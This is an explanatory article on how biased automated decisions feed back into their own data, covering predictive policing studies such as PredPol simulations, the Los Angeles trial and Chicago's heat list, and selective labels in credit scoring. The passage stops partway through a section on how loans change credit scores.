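# How bias, opacity and weak accountability reinforce one another in deployed AI systems

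## What an amplification loop is and what its parts are

An amplification loop is a cycle in which an automated system's biased decisions alter later data, people or oversight, so that the bias persists or grows. Organisations use automated systems to help decide who gets a loan or a job interview and which streets the police patrol. Many also periodically retrain the underlying model, which means refitting it on newer data, and some of that data exists only because of the system's earlier recommendations.

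Predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crime will happen, is the best-known example. Owen King's review, for Loyola University Chicago, of the mathematician Cathy O'Neil's 2016 book *Weapons of Math Destruction* illustrates it with two imaginary neighbourhoods, one richer and mostly white, the other poorer and mostly Black. Police have made more arrests in the poorer one for vagrancy, minor vandalism and marijuana possession. A model fitted to that history gives the poorer neighbourhood a higher score, so the department sends more patrols there. More officers notice more minor offences, and arrests rise. The department adds the new arrests to the data, the score goes up again, and more patrols follow. This cycle can occur even if people in the poorer neighbourhood offend no more often than people in the richer one.

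*Impact Assessment of Human-Algorithm Feedback Loops* (Matias and Wright, 2022) describes a Chicago police list of individuals that worked in a similar way. Each patrol produced new information about whom officers had met. The software moved people with more police contact up the list, and officers who followed the list then met those people again.

### Bias, opacity and accountability

In these cycles, bias means a systematic difference in errors or treatment between groups that is not justified by the quantity being predicted. A burglary forecast that is twice as high for one district as for another is biased if both districts have the same number of burglaries, but not if the first really has twice as many.

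Matias and Wright think the word is the wrong one for systems that adapt to behaviour. Bias, they argue, is a charge to bring against a judge who ought to be impartial, whereas a list like Chicago's works more like a mirror, and overpolicing white neighbourhoods as well would not have made the city any better off. That last point seems right as a point about goals. But a lender that claims to predict repayment has named a quantity, and anyone who can measure repayment independently can compare the model's errors for two groups against it. (Measuring it independently is often the hard part.)

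Opacity is the inability of a given party to see how a system decides or how it performs, so a claim that a system is opaque is incomplete unless it specifies to whom. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025), drawing on work by Langer and König, distinguishes the opacity of an algorithm to its developers and owners from the opacity of the whole process around it to outside users. In the patrol example, a resident may not know that a score exists. The police department is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system to make decisions, and it may see every score without knowing how the vendor, the company that built the system, computes them. The vendor knows the code but may never learn how the errors are distributed across districts.

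*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These consequences need only be possible, and can be as informal as bad publicity. Transparency alone is not accountability, because it need not involve scrutiny by any particular forum. A police department that posts its forecasting code online is transparent but unaccountable if no council, court or inspector can demand an answer. A council with the opposite problem can cancel the contract but has no error figures with which to judge the system.

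### Reinforcing and correcting loops

A thermostat set to 21 degrees switches the heating on when the room falls to 19 and off once the room has warmed up. This is a correcting loop, because the gap between the actual and the set temperature triggers the heating that closes it. Now suppose an electrician swaps the wires, so that the heating comes on when the room is too warm. At 22 degrees the heater starts, the room reaches 23, and the heater stays on. The parts are the same, but this is a reinforcing loop, because a small deviation grows each time round.

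Suppose each round of feedback multiplies a deviation by a fixed number *k*, so that a starting deviation *e* becomes *kⁿe* after *n* rounds. An amplification loop is one where *k* is 1 or more. With *k* = 0.5, ten rounds reduce the deviation to about a thousandth of its original size. With *k* = 1.1, ten rounds make it 2.6 times as large. With *k* = 1, the deviation stays the same, so an early bias persists.

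Even a strongly reinforcing loop eventually levels off instead of multiplying by a constant forever. A district's share of patrols, for example, cannot pass 100%. For this reason, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, put less weight on the sign of a loop than on where the system settles and whether that state is desirable.

### Five places where a decision can feed back

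Pagan and colleagues describe the path from a person to a decision as a chain of steps, which a loan application can illustrate. Someone from the population applies for a loan. The applicant has some real capacity to repay, θ, which nobody can observe directly, so the lender relies on features *x*, such as a credit score, as stand-ins. A model *f* turns these features into a predicted probability of repayment, *ŷ = f(x)*, and the lender approves the loan if *ŷ* reaches a cut-off. The borrower later repays or defaults, which is the outcome *y*, and the lender can add the pair *(x, y)* to the data used to retrain the model. A loop forms when the decision influences another step in the chain, and each step it influences makes a different loop.

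In a sampling loop, the decision changes who is in the next sample. When a speech-recognition product works badly for non-native speakers, some of them stop using it. As a result, later training data comes mostly from native speakers, and the product can get even worse for non-native speakers.

An individual loop changes the person, as when a news feed that keeps promoting one kind of article on a political issue shifts the reader's opinion. A feature loop changes only the measurements of the person. For example, a borrower's credit score rises after repayment or falls after a default, and the lender will read that score at the next application.

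In the model loop, a system's decisions affect the data later used to retrain it. A lender learns whether the applicants it approved repay, but not whether those it refused would have (the problem of selective labels). Similarly, employers see the work only of the people they hired, and police record crime where they patrol.

In an outcome loop, a prediction changes the outcome before anyone records it. If a lender's model rates a borrower as risky, the lender may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The loop closes only if the lender then uses that default as data, for instance to retrain the model.

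One lending decision can set off all five types of loop at once. People also react on purpose, for example by opening several credit lines to raise their score without becoming better able to repay. Pagan and colleagues call such loops adversarial. The five types cover every example in the 27 papers that the team reviewed for the published version, reprinted in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025), though a sixth type could still exist.

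The classification is useful because different loops act on different kinds of bias. Sampling and model loops affect how well the data represent each group, while feature and outcome loops affect how well the measurements fit each group. An individual loop is harder to deal with because better measurement will not repair it. The data may already describe people quite accurately, and the unfairness lies in how earlier decisions shaped them.

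The team simulated a platform with 1,000 users in two groups and one item to recommend, to see what each loop does by itself. Group 1 started out more interested in the item, on average, than group 2, except in the feature experiment.

| Loop | What the recommendation changed | Where the simulation went |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Users who got no recommendation left, and newcomers resembled those who stayed | Group 2 shrank from 504 users to 89 |
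| Individual | Users' real interest moved towards what they saw | Interests polarised and the gap between the groups widened |
| Feature | Clicks updated each user's record | An initial underestimate of group 2's interest disappeared |
| Model | Only users who got the recommendation supplied new training data | Errors vanished quickly for group 1 and much later for group 2 |
| Outcome | The chance of a click rose or fell by 20% | Predictions settled about 0.2 away from true interest, too high for one group and too low for the other |

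In the feature result, the feedback reduced bias. The platform began by underestimating group 2's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Because each round of clicks supplied accurate information, the error was close to zero after 50,000 steps. If the clicks had been biased in the same way as the starting data, more rounds would not have removed the error.

The model loop also eventually corrected itself, partly by luck. Noisy records put a few users in group 2 above the cut-off, so they got the recommendation, and the model slowly learned about the rest of their group from their responses. Exploration means deliberately making some decisions that the model would not make, to learn their outcomes.

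In the sampling experiment, by contrast, the groups started at 496 and 504 users, so the loop created an imbalance in numbers rather than amplifying an existing one. Counting users at launch would have revealed no problem, which supports Baumann's criticism that many fairness audits examine a model's outputs at a single point in time.

The simulated users follow rules that the researchers chose, so the results show that feedback can perpetuate, reinforce or reduce bias, depending on which step it reaches and what information it carries, but not how often each happens in a bank or a police department. Matias and Wright give another reason not to treat feedback as bad in itself. In 2020, ranking algorithms on social media spread Black Lives Matter hashtags, press coverage grew, and more people came to protests and posted about them. This was a reinforcing loop that served an end Matias and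 Wright favour.

### Where the idea comes from

The sociologist Robert Merton described the basic pattern in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). In his example, depositors at a solvent bank hear a rumour that it is failing and rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. The belief was false at the start, but the behaviour it provoked made it true. The believers can then cite the collapse as proof that they were right, and Merton called the result a "reign of error".

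Merton's main subject was race. White trade unionists in the United States kept Black workers out of their unions, arguing that they were strikebreakers. Exclusion left many of those workers with few jobs open to them except the ones strikers had vacated, so the unionists were right that Black workers broke strikes but had cause and effect backwards. As evidence, Merton pointed out that Black strikebreaking virtually disappeared in industries where unions had begun to admit Black members. He also described the opposite of a self-fulfilling prophecy, a "suicidal" prophecy that changes behaviour so much that it fails to come true. A warning that leads to a repair would be an example.

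*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) explains that recent work on machine learning uses the term "performative prediction" for predictions that influence the outcomes they aim to predict. The higher interest rate that helps cause a default fits Merton's pattern closely. The patrol cycle fits it less well. Merton's bank did fail, whereas extra patrols can raise the number of recorded offences without changing the number committed, in which case only a prediction about the records comes true.

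In 1996, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum divided bias in computer systems into three kinds. Preexisting bias comes from social institutions and practices, technical bias comes from technical constraints, and emergent bias arises once people use a system. An amplification loop can link preexisting bias to emergent bias. For example, old arrest patterns enter the data, and using the model then adds a distortion that was not there when it was installed.

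O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction* drew a wide readership's attention to opacity. Her "weapons of math destruction" are models that combine opacity, scale and damage. The people they affect cannot see how they work, and the models reach a great many people and act against their interests. Scientific American's review of the book quotes her account of a score for the risk of reoffending. A high score contributes to a longer sentence, the longer sentence and the criminal record make work harder to find, and if the person offends again, the new offense can count as a success for the model.

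### Feeding the bias or failing to stop it

King's review objects that O'Neil's definition identifies a class of models by their opacity, scale and damage without explaining how such models come about. Newer writing often leaves the same gap. *Responsible AI* (2026) lists algorithmic bias, transparency gaps and accountability gaps side by side as risks. *Decoding the Black Box* (2025) goes further and presents self-fulfilling loops as a consequence of deploying "opaque and biased" systems. One of its examples is a financial algorithm that marks certain neighbourhoods as risky, after which investment falls, residents have fewer opportunities, and the rating starts to look correct. Bias drives that loop, but opacity has no obvious role in it, because investors who trusted the rating would still stay away even if the lender published every line of the algorithm. In *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026),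 practitioners also describe AI bias as a feedback loop running through healthcare, education and employment, which is evidence of what professionals perceive, not a measurement of any loop.

An audit that leads to a repair is a correcting loop. Like a thermostat, it has to detect a problem and then trigger a correction. Opacity blocks the first step and weak accountability the second. Perhaps they only allow bias that has other causes to persist. A stronger claim is that bias also weakens the oversight itself, as when biased patrols produce arrest figures that seem to justify the patrols, and a reassured city council asks fewer questions. Finding bias, opacity and weak accountability in the same system does not show which is happening. The stronger claim needs evidence that bias itself makes a system harder to inspect, or makes the people responsible for it harder to hold to account.

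## Predictive policing and the records it creates

Much of the research on predictive policing concerns one product, PredPol, because its founders published the algorithm while most vendors keep theirs secret. Professors at the University of California, Los Angeles developed the software and released it in 2011. For each shift, it marks the 500-by-500-foot boxes on a map where it forecasts the most crime, and officers patrol those boxes when they have time. The forecasts use only the type, place and time of past crimes. According to The Markup, a news organisation that investigated PredPol in 2021, the company has claimed that leaving out race eliminates the possibility of civil rights violations.

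### From records to patrols

The algorithm borrows a model of earthquake aftershocks. One burglary makes another one nearby more likely for a while, much as one tremor makes another more likely, and the effect then fades. For box *n* at time *t*, the predicted rate of crime is

λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

where the sum runs over the times *tᵢ* of all earlier recorded crimes in that box. The background rate of the box is μₙ, θ is the average number of follow-on crimes that each crime sets off, and ω controls how quickly the effect fades. Say θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1 per day. A burglary this morning then adds 0.02 to the number of crimes expected in the box per day, and about half of that is left after a week. The software estimates μₙ, θ and ω from past records.

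The formula treats all records alike, however they came about. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, point out that PredPol therefore predicts where someone will report or discover an incident, which is not the same as where crime will happen. They call crimes that residents report "reported incidents" and crimes officers come across on patrol "discovered incidents". If officers in a box notice a drug deal and log it, the predicted rate for that box goes up the next day, while the same deal in a box without a patrol goes unrecorded.

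### An urn with two districts

Ensign and colleagues studied this process by replacing PredPol with a model simple enough to prove theorems about. One officer covers two districts, A and B. An urn contains a red ball for each recorded incident in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every morning the officer draws a ball, puts it back, and goes to the district of that colour. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of that colour to the urn. The aim is for a district with 60% of the crime to get 60% of the patrols.

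The model makes generous assumptions. Officers find crime at its true rate in any district they visit and are equally observant in both, so none of them are prejudiced. The model keeps only a count of incidents. At first, residents report nothing, so all the data comes from patrols.

Take the case where both districts have the same crime rate. Days on which the officer finds nothing leave the urn unchanged, so only the other days matter. If *a* of the *N* balls are red, the next new ball is red with probability *a/N*, and the expected red share afterwards is

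(a + a/N) / (N + 1) = a/N

which is exactly what it was before. On average the share does not move, so nothing pulls it towards the correct 50%. Individual draws do push it up or down, but each new ball is a smaller part of a fuller urn, and eventually the share settles. Where it settles is partly luck. Mathematically, it is a random draw from a beta distribution (a type of probability distribution over numbers between 0 and 1) whose two parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. With one ball of each colour at the start, every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. With 80 red and 20 black, the red share typically ends up within about four points of 80%, even though the districts have the same amount of crime. A longer history with the same split fixes that split more firmly. In terms of the multiplier introduced earlier, this is a loop with *k* = 1, where an early bias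 persists without growing on average.

Suppose the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. The correct split of patrols is 47.6% to 52.4%, but an urn that starts there does not stay there. B gets 52.4% of the visits and also yields more crime per visit, so it supplies 54.8% of the new balls and its share grows. B's higher crime rate in effect counts twice, in where the officer goes and in what the officer finds there. The same drift occurs at every other split and stops only when B has all the patrols. Ensign and colleagues use a theorem by Henrik Renlund to prove that the urn ends up there with probability 1.

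The loop can take a very long time to distort the records. A's count grows roughly as B's count to the power 10/11, so B's count has to grow about 2,000-fold before the ratio of B to A moves from 1:1 to 2:1. If each district starts with 100 incidents on record, a single officer would need more than 7,000 years to reach that ratio. The theorem therefore describes where the loop eventually leads, and a police chief looking at the third year of data might see nothing unusual. A bigger difference in crime rates makes the loop much faster. So does dropping old records, which PredPol does by training on a limited window of time, because each new record then makes up a larger share of the training data.

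Ensign and colleagues also tested the urn with data from Oakland, California, taken from Kristian Lum and William Isaac's *To predict and serve?* (2016). The district with the most recorded incidents had an estimated 3.69 drug-use incidents a day and the runner-up had 2.82, so the first district should get 3.69 / (3.69 + 2.82) = 56.7% of the patrols. The urn started with 609 balls for the first district and 379 for the second, matching the police records. To imitate PredPol's limited memory, they gave every ball a 1% chance of disappearing each day. Over 1,000 simulated runs of 1,000 days each, the urn converged on sending every patrol to the first district. The same happened when they paired that district with a randomly chosen one that had only 7 recorded incidents but an estimated 2.36 drug-use incidents a day, although the first district's correct share was then 61.0%.

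### What residents' reports change

Residents can report a burglary whether or not an officer is nearby, so their reports counteract the loop. Let discovered incidents have weight *w* and reported incidents weight 1 − *w*, and let *x* be the first district's long-run share of patrols. On an average day the first district gains 3.69(1 − *w*) balls from reports and 3.69*wx* from patrols. The second gains 2.82(1 − *w*) from reports and 2.82*w*(1 − *x*) from patrols. The share stops moving when the first district's fraction of the new balls equals *x*:

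x = [3.69(1 − w) + 3.69wx] / [6.51(1 − w) + 3.69wx + 2.82w(1 − x)]

With equal weights, this simplifies to 0.87*x*² + 5.64*x* − 3.69 = 0, and the solution between 0 and 1 is *x* = 0.599. Other weights give these results:

| Weight on residents' reports | First district's long-run share of patrols |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 10% | 77.6% |
| 50% | 59.9% |
| 100% | 56.7% (the correct share) |

Giving reports even a small weight prevents a complete runaway, and at equal weights the error is only about three percentage points. The starting counts do not appear in the equation, so given enough time the reports also remove any bias in the original records. This is much more reassuring than the 100% result, but it assumes that residents of both districts report crime at its true rate. Ensign and colleagues suspect that this assumption makes the outcome look better than it would be in practice.

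The team also simulated PredPol's own algorithm on the same pairs of districts, training it on the previous 180 days of incidents and repeating each one-year simulation 300 times. The patrol shares fluctuated wildly from run to run and did not settle at the correct values, and adding reported incidents did not fully solve the problem. (Discarding some of the records from heavily patrolled districts did bring the average close to the correct share.)

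### Simulated cities

In the study that produced the Oakland numbers, Lum and Isaac wanted to compare police records with the actual pattern of crime, which is difficult because nobody has a complete list of crimes. They picked drug offences because a national health survey asks people about their own drug use. They combined the 2011 survey with a synthetic population, an artificial set of residents that matched Oakland's demographics, to estimate how many drug users lived in each part of the city. Estimated rates of drug use were fairly even across the city, but police made about 200 times as many drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere.

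Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's algorithm on the police's drug records for each day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents for policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates. This result shows only that the algorithm reproduced an existing bias, because the extra patrols did not affect the data. To simulate a feedback loop, they assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to the data for the next day's forecast. The gap in predicted crime between targeted and other locations then grew wider than it had without feedback.

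Nobody measured that 20%, and a national survey may not describe drug use in Oakland very well. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), where Lum and Isaac worked, answers the second objection in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*. It argues that the feedback result does not depend on the survey estimates, because even representative crime data would become unrepresentative once police acted on the forecasts. This seems right, though the claim that the harm would fall on Black residents does depend on the estimates.

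The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA) used simulations in *Bias in algorithms* (2022) to test which conditions produce a runaway loop. It modelled two districts with the same crime rate, one starting with 20% of the patrols and the other with 80%. When patrols followed each district's share of recorded crime, the split never changed. When FRA used a basic machine-learning classifier called naive Bayes instead, the second district had every patrol after about 40 weeks. Even when the districts started with equal patrols, the classifier amplified chance differences until one district had them all. In ten such runs, each district ended up with every patrol five times, after 75 weeks in some runs and more than 400 in one.

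FRA's other simulation covered 25 neighbourhoods and used an aftershock model like PredPol's. Most patrols went to the five neighbourhoods with the highest predicted crime. Those five started with 50% more recorded crime than the rest, although true crime was the same everywhere. After a year, the predicted gap had widened. In a further test, the top five had more true crime and the historical records were accurate, but the model still came to overestimate crime there. Correcting the old data would therefore not have been enough to prevent the feedback loop.

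These simulated cities had no human decision-makers, and FRA warns that real officers would question and override some of the forecasts. FRA also assumed that a patrol makes police five times as likely to detect a crime. A smaller effect would presumably weaken the feedback loop.

### When victims do not call the police

PredPol's defenders say police should use the software for crimes such as burglary, which victims usually report, and the urn model offers some support for this view. But people do not report crime equally everywhere. Suppose residents of Oakland's first district reported only half of the incidents there and residents of the second reported all of them. A system that used only reports would then give the first district about 40% of the patrols when it should get 56.7%.

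Nil-Jana Akpinar and colleagues studied this problem in 2021 by simulating crime in Bogotá, Colombia. They generated artificial crimes, adjusted them to match each district's victimisation rate, and then deleted those that victims would not have reported. The reporting rates for each district came from a survey by the city's Chamber of Commerce, according to *Likelihood-Free Estimation for Spatiotemporal Hawkes processes with missing data* (2025), which builds on their work. As Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) summarise in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, both an aftershock model and a simple moving average predicted too few hotspots in districts where people rarely report crime. The simulation had no patrols, so this bias came from the data and not from a feedback loop. It could become part of one if people who distrust the police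 stop calling them, as FRA's surveys suggest some do.

Akpinar's team attributed the problem to the data rather than the choice of model. Chapman and colleagues argued the reverse in 2022. They ran PredPol's algorithm on artificial crimes scattered at random, and clear hotspots appeared within 48 days. When they switched off feedback, no hotspots formed. But Semsar and colleagues point out that police in that simulation could go only to the ten top-ranked regions, so the shortage of officers may have created the hotspots. Switching off feedback also changes the model's input data, not the model itself.

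### Baltimore, and the comparison with ordinary hotspot maps

Police mapped crime hotspots long before they had PredPol, and a hotspot map based on police records can create a feedback loop too. Semsar and colleagues therefore compared PredPol with kernel density estimation, a standard way of turning points on a map into a smooth picture of where crime is concentrated. One version used a month of records and another used a year. The simulation covered 300 days from January 2019 and used real crime records from Baltimore. Each day the algorithms placed officers, the officers detected some of the crimes around them, and those crimes went into the next day's data. With *k* officers in a neighbourhood, the chance of detecting a crime was 1 − 0.5ᵏ, so one officer would detect half of the crimes there and two would detect three-quarters.

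The team tested eight scenarios, with either 40 or 400 officers, with or without residents' reports, and with either all crimes or only aggravated assaults. PredPol detected the highest average share of crime over the 300 days in seven of the eight. It also had the smallest average gap between Black and White neighbourhoods in five scenarios when the team compared shares of police, and in six when the team compared police with the amount of crime.

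The trend over time was less favourable. Under PredPol, the distribution of police across neighbourhoods became more unequal in all eight scenarios. For the one-month map this happened in six, and for the one-year map in three. By most of the study's measures PredPol also amplified bias faster than the maps did, so its lead might not have lasted. (The one-month map was faster on one measure, the racial gap in police share.)

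The direction of the drift was also unexpected. When PredPol used only aggravated assaults, it increasingly favoured Black neighbourhoods for patrols. With all crime records, it drifted towards White neighbourhoods in most scenarios and overpoliced places such as Mount Vernon and Canton. An amplification loop reinforces whatever pattern the records contain, so the result depends on which crimes a department includes. Some apparent improvements in racial fairness occurred only because the simulation ended while patrols were shifting from one group's neighbourhoods to the other's and were approaching equality or had already passed it.

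The study's main weakness is that it treats the police database as a complete list of crimes. If Baltimore police had been more likely to record an offence in a Black neighbourhood, the simulation would treat that difference as a real difference in crime, and an algorithm that followed it would look fair. The team also gave every neighbourhood the same 40% reporting rate, which removes the problem that Akpinar's team found in Bogotá. PredPol may well be fairer than an ordinary hotspot map, but the study measured fairness only against the police's own records.

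### The Los Angeles trial

The strongest field evidence comes from a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map with 20 boxes to patrol, made by either an algorithm or a police analyst. The source was chosen at random, and the officers did not know which it was. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) compared arrests on algorithm days with arrests on analyst days.

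The racial make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days, either across the divisions as a whole (*p* = 0.70) or inside the boxes (*p* = 0.40). Chance alone would often produce differences this large. Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on algorithm days, but the algorithm's boxes also contained more reported crime. Arrests per crime were about the same as in the analysts' boxes in two divisions and lower in the third (8.5% against 14.9%).

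This is good evidence that replacing an analyst's map with PredPol's did not greatly change who was arrested, but much weaker evidence about the feedback loop. The trial targeted burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, which police learn about mostly from victims' reports, so officers discovered few incidents that could drive a runaway loop. Algorithm days and analyst days also alternated within the same divisions and added to the same records. A bias that built up over several months would have affected both, and comparing them could not have revealed it.

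Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They had no data on stops and searches that did not lead to an arrest, and they could not tell whether arrests under either kind of map were biased to begin with. They add that pessimism "may be warranted" if a department uses the software for offences where officers have a lot of discretion. The paper discloses that Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol and were directors of the company at the time. This is a good reason to want an independent trial, though it does not invalidate this randomised one.

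In his 2018 dissertation, *Human in the Loop*, Isaac, the co-author of the Oakland study, reanalysed the arrests and reached a different conclusion. He divided the arrests by the number of residents in each racial group and found a significant increase in Black arrest rates inside the algorithm's boxes, including a 122% rise in the Southwest division. He also showed that many arrests during the trial were for minor offences that PredPol was not trying to predict, which is a fair criticism of analysing all arrests together.

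The reanalysis is not convincing, though. The same people live in a division on both kinds of day, so dividing by population cannot change how much arrests rose for any group. It does change each group's weight in the statistical test, giving a lot of weight to small groups, such as the 3.4% of Foothill residents who are Black. Isaac himself cautions that the comparison ignores changes over time and may lead to spurious claims. The trial found no racial bias from PredPol, but it was unlikely to detect the slow kind that the urn model predicts.

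### Millions of real predictions

Most studies of PredPol had to simulate its output because the company did not release its predictions. Then Gizmodo, a technology news site, found them through a public Los Angeles police page that linked to PredPol's cloud storage, which had no password. Journalists downloaded 7.8 million predictions for 70 jurisdictions, some of them outside the United States. The Markup's analysis covered 5.9 million predictions from 38 American cities and counties between 2018 and 2021.

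The Markup compared the predictions with census data for block groups, which have 600 to 3,000 people each. In 32 of the 38 jurisdictions, the most heavily targeted 5% of block groups had a higher proportion of Black or Latino residents than the jurisdiction as a whole. In 27, they had a higher proportion of low-income households. The relationship between predictions and race or ethnicity was weaker across all block groups. The median correlation between the number of predictions and each group's share of residents was 0.16 for Black, 0.14 for Latino and −0.26 for White residents, on a scale from −1 to 1.

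The software made an unusually large number of predictions for some places. In Jacksonville, Texas, it predicted 3,276 assaults at one public housing complex over 614 days. Police made 31 arrests there in that time, and only four were for assault or domestic violence. The company replied that the department had caused duplicate predictions by setting up too many shifts.

It is harder to say whether this pattern is bias, meaning a difference that crime itself does not justify. Brian MacDonald, PredPol's chief executive, told The Markup that some areas got more predictions because people there reported more crime. The Markup had no independent measure of crime to check this against. His explanation works less well for drug offences, which officers mostly discover themselves. The company advises departments not to use the software to predict drug offences, yet The Markup found almost 9,600 drug-related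 predictions for Piscataway, New Jersey. MacDonald said that police agencies decide how to use the product.

A feedback loop also requires officers to act on the predictions, and there is little evidence that they did. The Markup sent more than 100 requests for public records, and nearly every department refused to say how officers had responded. In Plainfield, New Jersey, which provided data, officers responded to less than 2% of the predictions, although the records may be incomplete. In Los Angeles, the police commission's inspector general found that officers spent less than a minute at the majority of predicted locations. Among the departments that released arrest records, The Markup found no strong correlation between predictions and arrests.

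If officers ignore the boxes, the predictions create no new records and there is no feedback loop. The software would still reflect the biases of past policing but would not amplify them. This could be one reason why runaway feedback appears readily in simulations but has not shown up clearly in the field; another is that hardly anyone has had the data to look for it.

### A prediction about a person

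In late 2013 a Chicago police commander paid an unannounced visit to Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old Black man on the city's South Side, to warn him not to commit any further crimes. As Lum and Isaac recount, McDaniel had no record of violence and no recent contact with the police. An algorithm had identified him as likely to be involved in violent crime, as perpetrator or victim. He was one of about 400 people on the city's Strategic Subject List, or "heat list". As described earlier, police contact could move a person up this list.

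Matt Stroud reported in The Verge in 2021 that McDaniel's neighbours noticed the police attention and suspected him of being an informant. McDaniel was later shot twice, and he blames the list. If he is right, the prediction that he would be involved in a shooting was self-fulfilling, like the rumour in Merton's bank run, and each shooting would have made the algorithm look accurate.

This is only one case, and there is no way of knowing what would have happened without the visit. Someone the algorithm had correctly identified as in danger might have been shot anyway. The visit could also, in principle, have reduced the danger, since its stated aim was to prevent violence. But a 2016 evaluation by Saunders and colleagues, summarised by Isaac, found that the list had no measurable effect on homicides in the city.

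The same evaluation found that officers often used the list to generate leads in unsolved shootings. This creates a second way for predictions to become self-confirming, because a person on the list is more likely to become a suspect and be arrested, and the algorithm used arrest data. The Chicago Sun-Times reported in 2017 that 85% of those with the highest scores were Black men, some with no violent record, so Black men would have been the most exposed to either effect.

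### Systems in use by 2026

PredPol renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and closed at the end of 2023. Wired reported that SoundThinking, which sells its own patrol-planning software, was taking over parts of the business. Some cities have banned or abandoned such tools, but predictive policing has continued since the company closed. Baltimore's police began using predictive software around 2018, and Semsar and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the city was using more AI in law enforcement than before. The Netherlands has a national system called CAS, which divides the country into 125-by-125-metre squares and colours them by predicted risk. It was still running when FRA described it in 2022.

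Police also use algorithms to pick out vehicles. In November 2025 the Associated Press reported that the US Border Patrol was monitoring millions of drivers nationwide with cameras that read licence plates. An algorithm flags a vehicle as suspicious based on its origin, destination and route. Border Patrol agents may then alert local police, who stop the driver for something minor, such as speeding or an air freshener hanging from the mirror. The driver may never learn that an algorithm was involved.

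This arrangement could produce a model loop. Agents find out what is in the cars they stop but not what is in the ones they let pass, which is the problem of selective labels again. If the agency uses the results of its stops to refine the algorithm, routes that it already watches closely will supply most of the new evidence. Burglary victims call the police, and in the urn model even a modest number of such calls prevented runaway feedback. Smuggling rarely has a victim to report it, so discovered incidents would make up most of the data.

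## Credit scoring and the borrowers it changes

Police learn about some burglaries from victims, but nobody reports a loan that a bank should have made. Because of selective labels, a lender usually doesn't learn whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, unless the applicant borrows elsewhere and that loan appears on their credit report. Lending also changes people more directly than a patrol map does, through their credit records and the interest they pay. A biased credit model can therefore shape its own future data in several ways, some of which make the bias very hard to find.

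### Refusals leave no outcome

Suppose a lender approves anyone with at least an 80% chance of repaying, and its model is wrong about two kinds of applicant. It rates young homeowners at 85% when the true figure is 75%, and recent immigrants at 75% when the true figure is 85%. The lender makes 1,000 loans to young homeowners, sees 250 defaults instead of the expected 150, and becomes more cautious about them when it retrains. It makes no loans to recent immigrants, so nothing contradicts the 75%. In terms of the multiplier *k*, excessive optimism sets off a correcting loop, while excessive pessimism has *k* = 1 and persists. (A model that generalises from similar applicants may shift the estimate for immigrants a little, in either direction.)

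*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this difficulty, with bail as a main example. A judge finds out whether released defendants commit new crimes, but not what jailed defendants would have done. Judges also notice things that never enter the data, so a released defendant may differ from a jailed one with an identical file. Approved and rejected loan applicants may differ in the same way if a loan officer has met them. The paper's partial solution uses the records of more lenient judges, which include outcomes for people whom stricter judges would have jailed.

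Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness over the Set of Good Models under Selective Labels*, used a different approach and tested it on real credit-scoring data. They assumed that approval depended only on the recorded features and chance. This is more plausible for an automated lender, whose software uses only recorded features. But if the software rejects everyone below a cut-off, there are no approved applicants in that range to learn from, unless the lender approves some at random, at a cost.

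Missing outcomes also distort checks for fairness. One common rule, equality of opportunity, requires that people who would repay have the same chance of approval whatever their group. Suppose each of two groups contains 100 applicants who would repay, and a lender approves 90 of them in one group and 50 in the other. The true gap is 40 percentage points. But the lender can identify repayers only among the applicants it approved, so its records show a 100% approval rate for repayers in both groups. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) points out that a gap measured this way is always zero.

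Lenders can try to fill the hole by having a second model guess what refused applicants would have done. Valdrighi and colleagues work out what this does to a comparison of repayment rates between two groups:

measured gap = true gap + r₁ε₁ − r₀ε₀

Here *r* is the share of a group that the lender refuses, and ε is the average error in the guesses about them. Suppose the groups are equally creditworthy, and the second model underestimates repayment among refused applicants by 20 percentage points in both groups. If the lender refuses 50% of group 1 and 20% of group 0, the measured gap is 0.5 × (−0.2) − 0.2 × (−0.2) = −0.06. Group 1 looks six points less creditworthy only because the lender refused more of its applicants.

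In lending, bias can itself make a system harder to inspect, a possibility the first section left open. When a lender wrongly refuses an applicant, it never sees the repayments that would have shown the refusal was wrong. Even a legal right to the reasons for a refusal would not supply that evidence, because the reasons describe the model, not how the applicant would have repaid.

### How a loan changes the next score

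The standard model of what a lending decision does to borrowers comes from Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*. A person with credit score *x* repays with probability ρ(*x*). Repayment raises the score by *c*₊ points and default changes it by *c*₋, a negative number, so the average change from making the loan is

Δ(x) = c₊ρ(x) + c₋(1 − ρ(x))

In their simulation, repayment adds 75 points and default takes away 150, on a scale from 300 to 850. The average change is zero when 75ρ = 150(1 − ρ), which gives ρ = 2/3. A loan therefore improves the score on average if the borrower has more than a two-in-three chance of repaying, and lowers it otherwise. (One borrower in three still loses 150 points at the break-even.)

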